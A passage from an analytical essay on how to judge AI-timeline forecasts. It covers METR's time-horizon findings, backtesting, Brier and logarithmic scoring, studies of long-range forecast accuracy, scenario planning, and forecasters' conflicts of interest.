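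METR's findings contradict this less directly than they seem to. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, and says its estimate might be too high partly because the index focuses on checkable work. Progress on well-specified tasks could have doubled at Anthropic while progress on messier ones rose much less. But METR also found signs that the index sometimes understates how quickly AI's practical effects are growing. Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't repeat Naam's comparison there.

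The disagreement matters because a Superhuman AI Researcher must choose which experiments to run, and that choice can't be graded automatically. Two of the team's methods assume that research taste or the automation of research will keep improving at the recent rate. If AI's judgment is improving more slowly than its test scores, coding could be fully automated in 2027 while human researchers remain necessary for years. But AI can still speed up research considerably by saving time on coding and well-defined experiments, even if people keep doing the less defined work. Naam's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than against METR's finding that AI is already speeding up progress.

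## Checking a forecast before its date, and whether to publish one

By the start of 2028, people will know whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027. Someone who has to act on a forecast for 2040 can't wait until then to find out whether to trust it, but they can test parts of it within a few years if the forecaster has published enough detail.

### What can be tested early

A model that gives a date in 2040 usually implies something about 2028 too, such as how much computing power companies will use or how well AI will score on some test. The forecaster can publish these nearer predictions and see how they turn out.

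A forecaster can test a model immediately with a *backtest*, which fits the model to older data and compares its predictions with what followed. This is weaker evidence than a prediction published in advance, because the forecaster already knows what happened and may have chosen a model that matches it.

After a few years, anyone can also rerun the original model with the true inputs, as Hausfather and colleagues did for old climate projections and Crox did for Davidson's model. This separates errors in the inputs from errors in the model, and reveals any that cancelled each other out.

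Kwa doubted that backtesting METR's eight-parameter model was feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. If AI was doing 5% of research tasks and α is 0.2, automation made research only about 1% faster, far too little to detect. A model with no automation would fit those years about equally well, so a good fit would be no evidence for the part of the model that produces the 2032 date.

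Kwa suggested other ways to estimate how fast automation is spreading. Researchers could repeat studies of how much AI speeds people up, give older AI systems the jobs that people now use newer ones for, or count the things companies automate each year. Any of these could show well before 2032 whether the model's assumptions are badly wrong.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. For example, someone who knows only that half of the events on a list will happen can be calibrated by giving each a 50% chance.

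The *Brier score* also rewards telling the events apart. For each question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events. Forecaster A gives each a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives five of them 80% and the other five 20%. Forecaster C gives 100% to the five that B thinks likely and 0% to the rest. Four of the five likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones.

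| | Calibration error | Skill at telling events apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. The skill column, usually called *resolution*, is the average squared gap between how often the events in each of those groups happened and the overall rate of 50%. The Brier score equals 0.25, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. The 0.25 depends only on how often the events happened, so better forecasting can't lower it.

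The *logarithmic score* penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. C gave 0% to an event that happened, so C's penalty is infinite.

Both scores need a benchmark. If only 2% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event on the list 0% gets a Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no skill.

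### Why success on near questions counts only in part

Suppose two models both predict fast progress until 2030. In one, progress then continues, and in the other it stops because nobody will pay for larger training runs. Both assigned a 90% probability to the test scores that AI reaches in 2028. Those scores make both models more likely relative to models that predicted slower progress, but they don't change the odds between the two, which largely determine the forecast for 2040. A better short-term question would be one to which the two models assign different probabilities, such as whether companies have ordered the power stations they would need for training runs in the 2030s.

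The forecaster's skill may not carry over to long-range questions either. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it was measured less than a year ahead.

### How forecasts decades ahead have turned out

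Direct evidence about longer forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy found that many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong, and that even precise ones can be hard to check if nobody still reliably measures the quantity they predicted.

The best study is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It uses forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

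Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants. They also included a benchmark that gave every country the true average rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table shows the Brier scores:

| Subject | Years ahead | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
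| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Looking 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. In forecasts about borders, the specialists had no advantage.

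People can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, even when they spend only about a minute on each country, as these participants did. But the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The team chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from easy questions in a calm period. The nuclear specialists could also ask whether a country had a weapons programme and felt threatened, and they knew how earlier cases had gone, while people forecasting AGI have no earlier cases to learn from.

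Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for 2000 found a similar difference, perhaps because computing was already on a steady trend that forecasters could extend.

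The 0.76 is less impressive for anyone who cares about dates, because a technology predicted for 2020 counted as a success even if it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti cite another study that required the date to be right to within 30% of the forecast's time horizon. In that study, only 14% of forecasts for 11 years or more succeeded. Kott and Perconti also removed vague predictions and ignored technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, which they consider a serious limitation.

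AI may eventually provide better evidence. Companies that build AI forecasters can give them a snapshot of past data and ask about events that have since happened. Astral Codex Ten says the ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it for long-range forecasts. Researchers could then score thousands of forecasts at once. But if a little knowledge of later events leaked in, the AI would look like a much better forecaster than it is. Even if nothing leaked, the results would be evidence about AI forecasters rather than human ones.

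### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them asked how well AI would do on demanding tests. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

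| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate, but perhaps only because they expected more of their own field. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and that made them less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

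Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the formula. Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. With only 38 questions, a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed, but so far short-term accuracy hasn't helped identify whose long-term views to trust.

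Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that over the previous 18 months almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Most forecasters had expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had passed $100 billion by July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

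Todd had made the same mistake, giving AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In August 2025, Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's main explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

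Other evidence is more favourable to forecasters. In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was 20 points too low on a test of computer hacking but fairly close on the others. These forecasters did far better on FrontierMath than the panel Todd belonged to, where a forecast of 32% for a year later was still more optimistic than most, so the choice of forecasters can evidently affect accuracy as much as the choice of question.

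*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Moving every AGI date earlier in response to this record could correct the same mistake twice. Todd had already adopted the faster trend by the end of 2025, and the forecasts became more accurate. Panels have also raised their expectations since then. The record is a better reason to doubt forecasts from before 2026 that assume a return to slower progress.

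### The argument that some probabilities have no basis

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because nothing similar has happened before and there is no accepted theory to calculate from. The third way is personal judgment, which they regard as little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

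People might still trust the judgment of someone with a good record, but forecasters can hardly ever build one by predicting rare events. Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening. One forecaster gives each of them 0.1% and another gives each 1%. There is a 90% chance that none happens, in which case their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, although the second forecaster exaggerated every risk tenfold.

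Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that before a government restricts what people do, it needs reasons that those who disagree could accept. The tournament supports their view that such agreement is hard to reach. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more worried about AI than superforecasters were. Four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

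Much of this also applies to dates. AGI has no close precedents, and no known law connects computing power to the ability to do research. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. In that analysis, experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

But people who forecast dates can measure some of what their forecasts depend on, including computing power, test scores and how much AI speeds up engineers. Their forecasts can also be visibly wrong within two years. Estimating the probability of extinction also requires guesses about how future AI systems will behave and how people will respond, which are much harder to check early. Probabilities near the middle of the scale are also easier to score. The argument is therefore weakest against a forecast of an Automated Coder in the next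 few years, and much stronger against a probability of AGI by 2070.

Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists are a partial counterexample. They had few precedents and no exact theory, but their judgments still contained information about the next 25 years. So a probability that lacks the first two kinds of justification isn't necessarily worthless, but someone has to show that judgment works on the kind of question being asked. Nobody has shown this for extinction.

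Another reply is that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid relying on one. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that sells forecasts, points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that every decision already implies a forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if AGI arrives by 2035. An official who cares only about the average cost should buy it if the chance of AGI by then is above 1/20, or 5%. An official who turns it down is acting as though the chance is no higher than that.

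The reply is correct, but the official only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 5%, and may have good grounds for that without being able to choose between 20% and 40%. Having to decide also doesn't improve the evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that officials must act on a guess and still object to presenting it as a measurement.

When forecasting dates, it is usually better to publish the probability and its basis, even though the probability would fail a strict reading of the IPCC's rule. A single published probability of extinction is harder to defend, and a government should not rely on one to justify a costly restriction.

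### Ranges, scenarios and plans that work in many futures

A forecaster who can't choose between 20% and 40% can publish the range. Every figure in that range is above 5%, so the official should buy the $1 billion safeguard. A range of 2% to 10% falls on both sides of 5%, so the official would need some other rule, such as avoiding the worst loss. Ranges are harder to score, since a forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. A range is most useful when the forecaster explains which assumptions produce each end.

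Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible situations that would have serious consequences and need more preparation. Officials could likewise ask how to prepare for several possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Two officials who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their aims and powers differ. The team adds that plans for difficult scenarios often help in easier ones.

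Planners can compare policies across scenarios before giving the scenarios any probabilities. In this invented example, each figure is the total cost of preparation and damage, in billions of dollars:

| Plan | AGI by 2030 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Start small, and expand if warning signs appear | 35 | 15 | 5 |

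Waiting could cost up to $80 billion more than the best plan for the same scenario, compared with up to $20 billion more for preparing fully and up to $15 billion more for starting small. Starting small is therefore the safest choice for someone who wants to limit regret and has no idea which scenario is likely.

Probabilities still affect the choice. If the two later scenarios are equally likely, starting small has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of AGI by 2030 is below 40%. People who put that chance at 5% and 35% can therefore agree to start small, but someone who puts it at 60% should prepare fully now. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help under a range of estimates and are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Such policies don't always exist, though. A long pause in AI development, for example, would be very costly if the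 danger is small.

Scenario planners also use probabilities without writing them down. They leave out alien invasions because they think them too unlikely, and with limited money they have to decide how much to spend on each of the remaining scenarios. It makes sense to use scenarios to find good plans, and to use probabilities, even rough ones, to choose between plans that conflict.

### Who gains from the answer

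An AI company looking for investors may benefit from forecasting an early date, and one facing new regulation may benefit from a reassuring forecast. A safety organisation may attract more donations if people are alarmed. A well-known sceptic may lose readers by admitting that progress is fast.

These incentives don't always produce the expected errors. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied. But when nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Todd found that leaders of AI companies, who gain from excitement about AI, were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who ignored them because of their interests would have made worse forecasts over those 18 months. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but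 it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Conflicts of interest can affect the evidence as well as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. The version of a model that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

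The team therefore wants independent groups to routinely test influential forecasts. These groups would challenge the main assumptions, publish how the results change when those assumptions change, and compare predictions with events as they happen. So far, volunteers have done most of this work, including the physicist who examined the code behind *AI 2027*. The team wants universities, governments, non-profits and international bodies to share the work so that it doesn't depend on a single funder. The team also says forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

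Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and may make the same errors. They themselves thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments, and they used AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in economists, historians of technology and other outsiders. These outsiders would need time to learn the subject and access to company data that even forecasters often lack.
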